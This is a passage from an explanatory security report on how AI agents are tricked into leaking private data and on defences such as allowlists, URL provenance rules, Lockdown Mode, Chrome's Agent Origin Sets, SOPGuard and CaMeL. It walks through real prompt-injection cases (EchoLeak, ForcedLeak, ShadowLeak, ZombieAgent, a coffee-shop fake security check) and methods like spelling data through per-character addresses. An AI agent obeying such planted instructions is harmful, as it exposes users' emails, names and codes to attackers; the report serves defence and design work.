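An approved domain can also get a new owner, who then receives any data the agent sends there. Salesforce's Agentforce is a platform for building agents that work with customer records. In 2025, the security company Noma planted an instruction in a web form that businesses use to collect enquiries. When an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent put customer data in the address of an image on an approved domain that had changed owners.

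Salesforce's content security policy blocked images from unknown sites, but it still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. The domain was on sale for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025). Researchers registered it and received the data on their server.

Noma named the attack ForcedLeak. The security policy provided some protection. Salesforce Ben reported that Noma said the theft "would have been impossible" without a way around the policy.

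Salesforce took back control of the domain and corrected its policy. It also began blocking its agents from sending output to addresses not on a trusted list. This second list closes more outbound channels, but as with the first, Salesforce has to keep control of its own domains on it.

### A relay on an approved domain

Microsoft 365 Copilot's approved site always belonged to Microsoft, but it could forward requests to other sites. The security company Aim Security found this flaw, called EchoLeak, in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts.

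An attacker sent an employee an email that looked like normal business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email as background and followed instructions it contained. Its answer included an image whose address contained private data. Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.

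The content security policy would have blocked an image on the attacker's server, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other pages to make previews. The image's address pointed to this service and included the attacker's address as an input. The employee's browser contacted only Microsoft, and Microsoft's server then contacted the attacker's. The employee didn't have to click anything.

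Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral predict that a strict content security policy would stop this kind of attack, but they didn't test any defences. Copilot already had a policy that blocked unknown sites, so a stricter one would also have to exclude any approved service that fetches addresses for other people. If a product needs such a service, the researchers suggest that the service accept only addresses with a valid, short-lived signature. This helps only if the product's software doesn't sign whatever address the model writes.

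### Redirects

An approved site can also redirect an agent to an unapproved one, and most software follows redirects automatically. Some websites redirect visitors to any address specified in a link. OpenAI warns that if a safety check examines only the first domain, an attacker can sometimes route traffic through a trusted site to their own server.

As with the crawler Firecrawl, the harness has to check every redirect before requesting the new address. If it checks only the first and last addresses, a server in the middle can record the data before redirecting the agent. Checking after the software has followed the whole chain is too late, because every server in the chain has already received a request.

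These checks wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, which used a relay. The agent's tool or the user's browser can refuse to follow a redirect because it makes the next request itself, but with a relay, the approved service makes that request from its own server, which the harness doesn't control. A designer can therefore handle redirects in code but has to find any relays before approving a site.

### A faulty check in Browser Use

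A list of approved sites doesn't help if the software misreads the address. Browser Use, a popular open-source framework for browser agents, had this problem until 2025. It let developers list allowed domains and checked each address against that list before the browser opened it.

A web address can include a username and password before the host, separated by a colon. The check in Browser Use tried to remove the port number by deleting everything from the first colon onward. If the address included a username and password, this deleted the real host and left the username, which the check compared with the list of approved sites. An attacker could therefore pass the check by using an approved site's name as the username. The browser would still connect to the real host, which could be an internal service that outsiders can't normally reach.

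*The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, partly because the list was the framework's only security mechanism. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.1.45. To avoid such errors, a check should get the host from a standard address parser, preferably the one the browser uses.

The researchers describe the list as "deny-by-default", but their published code allowed every site if the developer hadn't set a list. Approving a domain also approved all of its subdomains, which is convenient but means trusting everyone who can publish on any of them.

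### Questions to ask before approving a domain

Together, these failures suggest several questions for a designer:

1. **Can a stranger collect data anywhere on the site?** Forms, uploads and visible request logs all allow this. So do public comments, if the agent can post them. The attack on Comet would have worked with only Reddit, Gmail and Perplexity on the list.
2. **Whose account will the agent use?** If the site accepts uploads or messages, the harness should allow only the user's own account and reject any credentials that come from a page or document.
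3. **What else does the same host offer?** Approving a host for its documents may also approve its forms. A check that includes the path can sometimes separate them.
4. **Can the site forward a request?** The designer should look for preview services, image relays and other features that fetch an address someone else supplies.
5. **Who controls the domain and its subdomains?** Somebody has to renew the company's own domains and remove those it no longer uses.
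6. **Which outbound channels does the list cover?** A list for one channel may not apply to another.

The last question is easy to overlook when a product has a single setting for network access. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's web search and fetch tools bypass the product's network limits entirely. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) reports another leak in Antigravity, which used images in the chat.

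The questions are hard to answer for a large site with hundreds of features. Willison called finding domains that cannot leak data "a tricky proposition", and Rehberger thought it quite possible that other sites on Claude's default list allowed similar attacks. An approved site can also add a form or a preview service later, so one review isn't enough.

### What a short list costs

A list short enough to review carefully removes most of the value of general browsing. A list of 1,000 sites would cover about 0.004% of the hosts in the half of the Common Crawl collection that Khodayari and colleagues searched. Those 1,000 might include most of the sites a person visits in a typical week, but people often use an agent to find pages they don't already know about, such as the manual for an old boiler or a small hotel's website.

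The product could ask the user for permission whenever the agent needs another site. OpenAI objects that frequent warnings and false alarms can train people to click through without thinking. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, but Anthropic also found that they paid less attention as they saw more requests.

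A strict boundary can reduce warnings if the agent rarely needs to cross it. Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that blocked network access by default and let the agent work freely on the user's project inside it. Permission requests fell by 84%. This suits programming, where much of the work involves files already on the computer, but an agent comparing boilers would need a new site at almost every step.

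An allowlist is a good choice for an agent with a narrow job, such as answering questions from a company's own documentation. For general browsing, OpenAI checks whether the exact address was already public instead of relying on the site's reputation.

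## Restricting an agent to addresses it did not compose

Unlike an allowlist, which limits who can receive an agent's requests, a URL provenance rule limits what the requests can contain. It lets the agent open an exact address only if the address came from an approved source and the model didn't compose it. The source might be the user's message, a list of search results, or an index of pages that were public before the conversation began.

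Under a strict provenance rule, the model can't write private data into an address, even if it tries to follow a planted instruction to do so. The rule also doesn't require anyone to decide which sites are trustworthy, so the agent can use far more of the web than a short list of approved sites would allow.

### Checking the exact address

To enforce the rule, the harness keeps a record of addresses from approved sources. When the model asks to open a page, the harness looks for that exact address in the record and refuses the request if it isn't there. Suppose a search returned this address from the invented library catalogue:

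`https://library.example/books/search?subject=gardening&page=2`

The model can open an address containing "gardening" if that address is in the harness's record. If a planted instruction gets the model to replace "gardening" with the user's phone number, the new address won't be in the record, so the harness won't send the request.

The harness has to compare the whole address. If it compared only the host and path, the altered address would pass, because the phone number is in the query string.

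Data can leak even if every address the agent opens must exactly match one from an approved source. The source may contain an address that the model wrote, or the model may have so many approved addresses to choose from that it can encode the data in its choices. Researchers used the second method to get private data out of both ChatGPT and Claude.

### OpenAI's check on images

OpenAI's first version, in December 2023, covered images in ChatGPT's answers. Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT website used an OpenAI service to check whether the image's address was safe. OpenAI called this feature url_safe.

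Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called OpenAI's check "a half-baked solution". ChatGPT's iOS app didn't have the check yet, so the leak still worked there. He also expected that attackers could get data past the check by hiding it in a less obvious part of the address, such as a file name.

OpenAI didn't explain how url_safe made its decisions. Johann Rehberger, who had reported the image leak to OpenAI, worked out some of the logic by experiment and presented ways to bypass the check at the Black Hat Europe conference in 2024. According to his blog, Embrace The Red, OpenAI tightened it around August 2025, which stopped the attacks he had presented.

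### ShadowLeak

ChatGPT can also open pages from OpenAI's own servers, without displaying anything in the user's browser. *ShadowLeak* (2025), by the security company Radware, showed that this route could leak a user's email. Radware tested Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches many sources to answer a question, while it was connected to a work Gmail account.

The attacker sent the user an email with instructions in text too small or too pale to notice. When the user asked for a summary of the day's emails, the agent took names and addresses from other messages, added them to the query string of a URL on the attacker's server, and opened the URL. The plain version of the attack worked about half the time. The attack worked considerably more often when Radware made the request sound urgent and the URL look like part of a personnel check.

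Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, it never crossed the employer's network. Blocking every unknown site on that network would not have stopped the leak, and the employer would have had no record of the request. Customers can't add this protection themselves, so the company that runs the fetch tool has to check the addresses.

OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published its findings in September 2025. After the fix, ChatGPT opened an address only exactly as it had received it, even when instructed to add something. This provenance rule was lenient because the address could still come from a stranger's email.

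### ZombieAgent

Radware then found a way around the new rule. In its *ZombieAgent*, the malicious email listed ready-made addresses, one for each letter, each digit and the space. The agent spelled out the private data by opening the matching addresses one after another, so it never had to compose an address. The attacker read the characters from the server's log.

*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* attributes this to OpenAI's failure to restrict adding a single letter to an address. Radware's slightly different explanation is more troubling for a provenance rule, because the attacker had added the letters in advance and the agent opened every address exactly as it appeared in the email.

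OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from opening an attacker's address that came from memory, and from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open Gmail. Radware used a shared file to store an instruction in memory that told ChatGPT to read the attacker's email at the start of every exchange. ChatGPT could then open the attacker's addresses because they came from the email rather than from memory.

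Banning addresses from memory therefore achieved little while the agent could still use addresses from email. An attacker needs only one approved source that accepts text from strangers, because instructions in any other source can direct the model to the approved one.

Radware reported ZombieAgent on September 26, 2025, and three days later sent a version that it said worked every time, though it doesn't give the number of trials. OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16. After the fix, ChatGPT opened links from emails only if they met a stricter test, such as appearing in a well-known public index.

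### OpenAI's index of public pages

OpenAI described a general form of this check on January 28, 2026. The check uses a crawler that finds public pages as a search engine does and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to open a page or load an image automatically, software checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact address.

If the address is in the index, ChatGPT can open it. Otherwise, OpenAI's software either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user before opening the address. Rehberger believes ChatGPT also accepts any address that the user typed into the chat.

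The index greatly limits which addresses an attacker can use. Anyone can invent an address and email it to a user within seconds, but the address won't be in the index until the crawler finds it on the public web. An address containing a particular user's phone number is unlikely to be there, because the crawler has never seen the user's conversation. OpenAI calls indexed addresses "much less likely" to contain private data, but doesn't guarantee that they contain none.

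This check depends on whether the crawler has recorded an address, not on who wrote it. For example, the model may reproduce the address of a well-known article from its training. ChatGPT can open that address if the crawler has also recorded it, because the address existed independently of the conversation.

On Embrace The Red, Rehberger calls the index a significant improvement but doesn't consider the problem solved. A large blog may already have 36 pages in the index, enough for one to stand for each letter and digit. The attacker would have to explain to the model which page stands for which character, but wouldn't need any new addresses. Rehberger described a version of this idea in 2023, and he notes that OpenAI's technical paper on the index acknowledges it.

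He is also concerned that some developers at OpenAI may not know the check exists and may build a feature that loads addresses without it. The missing check in the iOS app shows that this concern is realistic, and Rehberger found the same gap in the macOS app.

### Anthropic's fetch tool

Anthropic built a provenance rule into its fetch tool from the start. The company released the tool to developers in September 2025 with the statement that "Claude is not allowed to dynamically construct URLs". The tool can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, and only if they came from one of these sources:

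- The user's messages.
- Results from the developer's own tools.
- Results from earlier web searches or fetches.

Unlike OpenAI's index, this rule needs no crawler and lets the agent open a page published a minute ago, as long as its address is in the conversation. The disadvantage is that strangers can also put text in the conversation, including addresses.

Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, was impressed that the tool refused addresses the model had composed, since most published leaks of this kind relied on such addresses. But he pointed out that a "user message" may contain more than the user's own words. Many applications paste an email or document into the same message as the user's request. The harness then treats an address written by a stranger as though the user had supplied it. Anthropic also warned developers of "residual risk".

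### Paul's coffee shop

In July 2026, the developer Ayush Paul showed in *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) how much the remaining choices could reveal. Paul tested the ordinary Claude app, which added a summary of recent conversations to every new one and could search the full chat history. Claude therefore had access to a good deal of information about Paul before it opened any page.

Paul first asked Claude to open an address on his site that contained his name. The fetch tool blocked the request because the address hadn't appeared anywhere. But the tool let Claude follow links on pages it had already fetched, and Paul controlled the links on his site.

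Paul built a page with a link for each letter of the alphabet. Each link led to another page with links for the next letter, and the site created these pages as Claude asked for them. When he asked Claude to spell his name by following the links, the name appeared in his log one letter at a time.

In this first test, Claude was doing what its user had asked. Tricking it took more work because Paul's simple injections were unreliable and Claude was suspicious of several cover stories, including one about a loyalty scheme. He succeeded with a coffee shop website that had a fake security check asking AI assistants to identify their users. Claude revealed Paul's name, employer and hometown, while the conversation he saw looked harmless.

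Paul had never told Claude his hometown, but according to dyb, Claude inferred it from the name of a high school hackathon. A user who carefully reviewed the stored facts might therefore underestimate what a leak could reveal.

Visiting the site wouldn't have helped the user spot the trick either. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) explains that the site showed the fake check only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude.

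Anthropic said it had already found the flaw internally, and it didn't pay Paul a reward. It fixed the flaw by preventing the fetch tool from opening links that appeared only in pages the tool had fetched. Claude could still open addresses from the user or from search results.

Paul's method closely resembles ZombieAgent, which Radware published six months earlier. In both cases, the company had stopped the model from writing addresses but let a stranger supply as many as were needed to leak the data.

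### The rule for developers

Anthropic seems to have made this change only in the Claude app. The Chinese version of its developer guide, *Web fetch 工具*, still listed links from earlier fetches as an approved source on November 10, 2026. A developer who keeps the default settings and gives an agent private data may therefore have the problem Paul found.

| Source of the address | ChatGPT | Claude app | Anthropic's developer tool, by default |
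|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Search result | Allowed if indexed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Link on a fetched page | Allowed if indexed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Model's own text | Allowed if indexed | Blocked | Blocked |

Developers can change these defaults with the "url_sources" setting, which can exclude an entire type of source or the results of a particular tool. Excluding the fetch tool's own results gives an agent roughly the same restriction as the Claude app.

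The setting also addresses the problem that some tools return text the model gave them. For instance, if a developer's tool runs a program that the model wrote, the program can print any address the model put in it. The address then appears in a tool result, so the harness allows it by default even though the model composed it, and the rule no longer protects the data. An error message that quotes the model's input can have the same effect.

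Anthropic gives developers two ways to filter such tools. An "except" filter rejects results from the tools it names and accepts results from all others, including any the developer adds later. An "only" filter accepts results only from the tools it names. The "only" filter is safer for an agent with private data, because forgetting to update it leads to a blocked page rather than a leak.

The fetch tool also blocks addresses that seem to contain a password or an access key, unless the secret appears in the developer's standing instructions or the text of the user's message. This adds some protection if another check fails, but it can miss a hometown or a single letter of a password, because neither looks like a secret.

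### How much a choice can reveal

If an agent can open any one of *n* addresses and the attacker can see which one it opens, each request leaks at most log₂(*n*) bits, because *k* bits can distinguish 2ᵏ possibilities. With 36 addresses, that is about 5.2 bits, enough to convey one letter or digit. Over *m* requests, the limit is *m* × log₂(*n*) bits.

dyb estimates that Paul's demonstration leaked about 30 characters in 30 requests, for a total of about 143 bits. Without the provenance rule, one request would have been plenty. An address of 250 characters, the longest that Anthropic's tool accepts, can hold up to 1,500 bits if each position allows 64 different characters.

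Doubling the number of addresses available to an attacker adds only one bit to what each request can convey. Rehberger suggests that an attacker could use thousands of indexed pages as a vocabulary. With 4,096 pages, each request would convey at most 12 bits, a little over twice as much as with 36.

Limiting the number of requests is therefore often more effective than shortening the list. Anthropic lets developers cap fetches in each turn but sets no cap by default. A cap of five would have stopped Paul's test after four letters, since Claude used its first fetch to open the site. Five requests are still enough to leak a six-digit login code.

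These figures are upper limits, because the model may make mistakes or give up partway through, and a name contains less information than the same number of random letters. Even a small leak can be harmful, since one bit is enough to reveal to a stranger whether the user has a certain illness.

The formula also covers only the choice of address, but the timing of a request can leak information too. If the agent has only one approved address, the formula gives log₂(1) = 0 bits, yet an attacker may still learn one bit from whether the agent opens it. A provenance rule can make leaks slow and awkward, but it can't eliminate them while the agent's decisions affect which requests outsiders see.

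### Caching and repeat visits

Rehberger proposes two ways to make the remaining leaks harder. The harness could save a copy of each page and reuse it for a few minutes, or it could refuse to open the same address twice in one session.

Both ideas target an attacker who reuses a small set of addresses as an alphabet. To spell "Anna", the agent would have to open the addresses for "a" and "n" twice each. With either measure in place, the attacker's server would receive only the first request for each letter. Rehberger acknowledges that some information would still get out, and he hadn't tested whether OpenAI already uses either measure.

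On their own, these measures would have done little against ZombieAgent. Radware needed to know the order of the characters, so it gave each character a separate address for each position. Covering the 26 letters and 10 digits in ten positions takes 360 addresses, and the agent never has to open one twice. An attacker can supply all of them with no extra effort if a stranger's email is an approved source. If the harness also requires every address to be in a public index, the attacker has to get all 360 indexed first.

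The index is even more effective against Paul's version. His site created a separate address for every combination of letters. With 27 choices at each step, ten characters produce about 200 trillion possible addresses, and no crawler could record more than a tiny fraction of them in advance.

Anthropic already caches pages to improve speed. But it manages the cache automatically and warns that the cache's behavior may change, so developers can't count on it to stop repeated requests. Users may also get outdated prices or news from cached pages.

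### Leaks that don't need a new address

A provenance rule covers only the addresses it checks, so an agent can still leak data through some forms. For example, an agentic browser might open an ordinary indexed page and type the user's phone number into its contact form. An address check could block the submission if the form uses GET, which puts the number in the address, but not if it uses POST, which sends the number in the body of the request.

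The same is true of tools that send messages or post comments. In the attack on Comet, the agent leaked a login code in a reply on Reddit, which required no unusual address. As with an allowlist, the harness also has to check every redirect.

Software that displays the agent's answer may also make its own requests. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports a flaw in how ChatGPT previewed HTML, the code web pages are written in. Crafted content could use the preview to leak chat data, even with ChatGPT's stricter Lockdown Mode on. OpenAI has since patched the flaw. The case supports Rehberger's worry about adoption, because a rule for the fetch tool doesn't automatically cover a preview that another team built.

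The rule doesn't stop prompt injection either. OpenAI says its index only prevents the agent from quietly leaking data through an address. A page in the index can still contain false statements or hidden instructions, and the agent can follow those instructions with any other tool it has.

### What the rule costs

A strict rule also blocks many harmless addresses. In the library catalogue, a person can get the third page of results by changing "page=2" to "page=3". An agent restricted to addresses from the conversation can't do this, even though the change reveals nothing about the user. It needs a source that already contains the new address.

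Since July 2026, a "next page" link in the Claude app hasn't been enough for the agent to open the next page. dyb points out that an agent that can't follow links can't work through multi-page results or navigate a software manual through its links. The user can paste in each address, but this defeats much of the purpose of using an agent.

dyb suggests letting the agent follow links only on sites that the user has named in the conversation. This would make manuals usable again and keep the agent from wandering onto an attacker's site. It wouldn't help a user who had asked about the attacker's site by name, though, and asking an agent to look up an unfamiliar coffee shop is a fairly normal thing to do.

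OpenAI's index allows links between public pages but excludes pages that the crawler hasn't found. Some of these are new or obscure, and others have an address meant for one person, such as a parcel-tracking page or a shared document. These personal addresses are the most likely to contain something private, so OpenAI can't easily make exceptions for them.

The rule will rarely affect a user who mostly wants summaries of published articles, but it may affect the first request from someone who asks the agent to check on a delivery or find hotel rooms for particular dates.

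## Keeping data read on one site from reaching another

A URL provenance rule stops an agent from writing private data into a URL, but an agentic browser can still read an email in one tab and type it into a comment box in another. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this. Designers have tried fixes ranging from taking away the user's logins to tracking where each piece of text came from.

### Browsing without logins

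The simplest fix is to run the agent's web tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's cookies, history or stored data. Trail of Bits recommends this to makers of agentic browsers as a short-term fix. A planted instruction may still send the agent to the user's mailbox, but the agent will find only a login page. The separate browser also stops the agent from changing anything in the user's accounts.

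As with a simple fetch tool, the conversation, the agent's memory and any attached files can still leak.

The separate browser also removes much of the convenience of an agentic browser, since the agent can't check an order or reply to a message without the user's logins. Trail of Bits suggests that users could log in again inside the agent's browser when a task needs it. This brings back some of the risk, especially if the login outlasts the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the ChatGPT Atlas setting that let Agent Mode use the user's logins was persistent, so turning it on for one task left it on for the next.

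For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes a rule based on how many origins have contributed text to the chat:

- If there are none, the agent can send requests anywhere.
- If there is one, the agent can send requests only to that origin.
- If there are several, the agent can't send any requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

Each attached file counts as its own origin. A web search counts as several origins, so the agent can search only before it has read anything else.

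Ordinary software can apply this rule without asking a model to judge anything. However, an agent that had opened one boiler maker's website couldn't then open another's to compare prices, though Trail of Bits considers the rule flexible. The rule would work best for an agent that does its whole job on one site.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode cuts the agent's connections to the outside and leaves the private data where it is. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business, education and healthcare customers, and OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June.

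In this mode, ChatGPT can read only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored, and its browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. This closes the gap left by OpenAI's index of public pages, because the attacker's server receives no requests, whichever pages the agent chooses.

Lockdown Mode also turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and limits images in its answers. ChatGPT keeps its memory, and users can still upload files. An instruction planted in a stored page or an uploaded file can therefore still distort an answer.

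Willison (2026) wrote that the mode "looks really good to me" and related it to the lethal trifecta. The mode restricts the trifecta's third condition, external communication.

The mode has gaps. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, it doesn't affect network access in the coding agent Codex, and personal users can turn it off for a single chat. In company workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so an administrator has to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises against letting an app write anything unless the administrator is sure an attacker can't see the result. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents every leak, and the flaw in ChatGPT's HTML preview bypassed the mode.

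OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode. It is a poor choice for someone who wants today's prices, because the stored pages it uses may be out of date. An executive who mostly asks questions about confidential documents gives up much less by using it.

### Agent Origin Sets

Chrome's Agent Origin Sets, which Google announced in December 2025, keep the agent online but limit it to sites relevant to the task. In the full design that Parker describes, Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each session. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and it can also click and type on read-writable origins.

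Suppose a user asks Gemini to buy the ingredients for a recipe. The recipe site could be read-only and the grocery shop read-writable, while the user's bank would be in neither set. If the recipe page contained an instruction to look up the user's balance, Chrome wouldn't give the model the bank's page. It would also withhold an advertisement in a frame from an unrelated site.

The model that plans the task proposes each new site, and a separate gating function accepts or rejects it. This function sees no web content, so a page can't give it instructions directly. Chrome also runs a check when a page tries to move the agent to a new origin by itself. If the model composes an address, ordinary software allows it only if it is already known and public, much like the check against OpenAI's index.

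Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious input. Hiding web content from the gating function answers part of this objection, but the planning model that proposes the sites has read text written by strangers. The gating function may then have to decide whether a shop it knows little about fits the user's request. A strict gating function will interrupt many ordinary tasks, while a lenient one may let in an attacker's site.

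Parker explained that Google's first version left out the read-only set because the company wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them. Google also offered researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the system's security boundaries.

Even the full design doesn't control which data goes where within the two sets. If a task needs both the user's mailbox and a public forum, the agent can copy any email into a forum post. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism, calling these permissions coarse because they only distinguish read-only access from read and write access.

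A malicious site inside the sets can also do harm without stealing data. In the minutes of a discussion at the web standards body W3C (2025), one participant asked what would stop a shop from using prompt injection to steer a buyer towards a slightly overpriced product. Another suggested a fixed "outer envelope", such as a set of sites where the agent may act. That would limit the damage, but a shop inside the envelope could still steer the buyer.

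### Labels in SOPGuard

Information flow control follows the data itself. The software labels data by where it came from and checks the label before sending the data anywhere. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, built a version called SOPGuard for BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. It has four steps:

1. **Label on reading.** When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard saves the text in a database along with the page's origin.
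2. **Carry the labels forward.** When the model writes something new, SOPGuard works out which earlier items it used and gives the new text all of their origins.
3. **Compare before writing.** When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's origins with the page's.
4. **Ask if they differ.** If any origin in the label doesn't match the page's, SOPGuard pauses the agent, and the user can approve or deny the action.

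Suppose the user asks for a summary of a friend's email about a trip and a museum's public page of opening hours. The email has the label {mail.example} and the museum page has the label {museum.example}. The summary uses both, so its label is the union of the two:

{mail.example} ∪ {museum.example} = {mail.example, museum.example}

If a planted instruction gets the agent to try to post the summary on a forum, SOPGuard prompts the user first, because neither of the summary's origins matches the forum's. It also prompts the user before the agent puts the summary in the museum's contact form, because part of the summary came from the email.

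But SOPGuard would warn the user even if the agent saved the summary as a draft in the user's own mailbox, because the museum's origin doesn't match the mailbox's. This warning is useless because the opening hours are public. SOPGuard's labels record where text came from but not whether it is secret.

The comparison is also strict, as in the original same-origin policy. The "http" and "https" versions of a site count as different origins, and so do its addresses with and without "www". If a company runs its mail and calendar on different hosts, the agent could therefore trigger a warning by copying a date from one to the other.

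Carrying the labels forward is the hardest step. A summary may share no sentence with the email it came from, so ordinary software can't trace it by searching for copied text. A cautious system could label everything the model writes with every origin in its history, but then, after the agent had read one email, the user would get a warning about every comment it posted elsewhere in that session.

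SOPGuard instead prompts the agent's own model to identify which earlier items it used. Wang and colleagues checked the answers against labels assigned by people, using text from two to ten origins and 100 test cases for each number of origins. They scored each case by dividing the number of origins in both the model's label and the correct label by the number in either. If the correct label is {mail, museum} and the model gives only {mail}, the score is 1/2. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 both averaged at least 0.955. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did somewhat worse, so SOPGuard may not suit agents that run on cheap models.

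This arrangement makes the protection depend partly on a model that may have just read a planted instruction. An attacker could try to make the model leave the mailbox out of the label. Wang and colleagues tested such attacks on 100 cases. Handwritten attacks hardly increased the leak rate, and attacks that another model refined over many attempts increased it only slightly. The attacks are difficult because one instruction has to both make the agent leak the data and mislead it about the data's source. Wang and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may exist.

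### The SOPBench tests

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SOPBench to measure how often browsers leak data between sites. They imitated ten kinds of private site, including banks, mailboxes and pharmacies, and filled them with invented data. They also imitated five places where an attacker could collect data: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Pairing each kind of private site with each destination gave them 50 combinations.

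In the main test, the user first had the agent do an ordinary task on the private site. The agent then moved to the destination for another ordinary task, such as replying to a post, and found a planted instruction there. Wang and colleagues counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted, so the results leave out partial leaks.

The tests covered five browsers and six models in total. The three open-source browsers (VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS) got 100 runs for each pairing and model. Perplexity's Comet and ChatGPT Atlas got only three, because the researchers had to run them by hand.

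With handwritten instructions, leak rates in the open-source browsers ranged from 3% to 100%, depending on the browser, model and pairing. Across all 50 pairings, the commercial products also leaked data often, Atlas with GPT-5.5 in 99 of 150 runs and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 92 of 150.

The leak rate depended heavily on the destination site. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data to Reddit in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on the private site. It leaked data to Google Forms in every run for nine of the ten private sites and in 81% of runs for the tenth. This may be because forms normally ask for information, so a request for the user's details looks like part of the task.

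Another model then refined the planted instructions over repeated attempts, which raised the range for Reddit to 31–73%. BrowserOS already warned its model about prompt injection, but this didn't solve the problem.

BrowserOS leaked data in 40% to 100% of runs on a smaller set of saved copies of real pages. This was no better than its results on the imitation sites, which might have been easier to exploit than real ones. Newer models may do better, given how much Anthropic's results on prompt injection have improved.

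#### Leaks without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS on pages with no planted instructions. When the destination page contained a private page in a frame and the user asked the agent to write a summary of the whole page in a text box, the agent copied private data into the box in every run. It did not copy any private data when it visited the two pages one after the other.

The 100% rate reflects the request more than the agent's reliability. A user who asks for a summary of everything on a page may well expect it to include the frame, without realising that the text box belongs to a different site. But the result shows that an agent can break the separation between sites while doing what it was asked. A detector that looks for malicious text can't prevent this, because no malicious text is involved.

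Detectors also did badly when Wang and colleagues tested five of them on pages with and without planted instructions. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the attacks but flagged between 6% and 44% of the harmless pages, depending on the site. BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the attacks. A label check depends only on where the text came from and where it is going, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

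#### Results with SOPGuard

SOPGuard reduced the leak rate in BrowserOS to 0.00, with or without planted instructions. Transfers the user approves don't count as leaks, so the rate doesn't measure how often people would approve harmful transfers.

SOPGuard increased the time per task by 2.07% to 5.79%. The largest percentage increase was from an average of about 55 seconds to 58. SOPGuard also costs more to run, because the model has to answer extra questions about its sources.

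Wang and colleagues found no significant loss of usefulness with SOPGuard on four sets of tasks. On three of those sets, though, BrowserOS completed only about 16% to 53% of the tasks without SOPGuard, so a small loss might have gone unnoticed.

SOPGuard should have caught the July 2025 attack on Comet, in which the agent read a login code in Gmail and posted it on Reddit. It wouldn't have caught the attack that Trail of Bits demonstrated on Instagram if the agent sent the stolen messages through Instagram's own chat, because the data would have stayed within one origin. SOPGuard also checks only the text that the agent writes into pages, so a browser would still need a URL provenance rule for the addresses it opens.

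The browser also has to protect the agent's own software. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven browser extensions. They found that an attacker who had already taken over the process displaying a web page could send forged user requests to the agent. Labels on web text wouldn't help much if the browser treated a forged request as the user's own.

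### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, tries to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models. One plans the task and can call tools but doesn't see untrusted text, and the other reads that text but can't call tools.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find the museum's opening hours and email them to their sister. Before the agent opens any page, the planning model writes a short program that fetches the museum's page, has the reading model extract the hours, and sends them to the sister's address. An instruction planted on the page might make the reading model return the wrong hours. But it can't add a step that opens the user's bank statements or change who receives the email, because the program is already written.

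CaMeL also tracks where each value in the program came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL checks each tool call against the data's origin and the context. This gives finer control than a sandbox that can only allow or block all email. If the sandbox allows email, an agent following a planted instruction can still send private data in a plausible message.

The design works best when the planner knows the steps in advance, so it is less suited to browsing, where a page often determines what the agent should do next. Meng and colleagues also point out that CaMeL relies on tools with fixed meanings, such as "send email". In a browser, the same click can open a message or delete it, depending on what is on the screen. Other researchers adapted CaMeL for agents that click and type, but a malicious page can still change its display so that a permitted click has an unintended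 effect.

### Labels that spread

A label can make an agent useless if it spreads to everything the agent does. Suppose the software marks an email as untrusted and doesn't let untrusted text influence a payment. Once the model has read the email, everything it writes afterwards might depend on the email, so the agent can't make any payments for the rest of the session, including one the user requested before the agent opened the email.

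Costa, Köpf and colleagues built a system called FIDES at Microsoft to reduce this problem (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can use that name in a later tool call, for instance to forward an email, without reading the email, so the model's context stays trusted.

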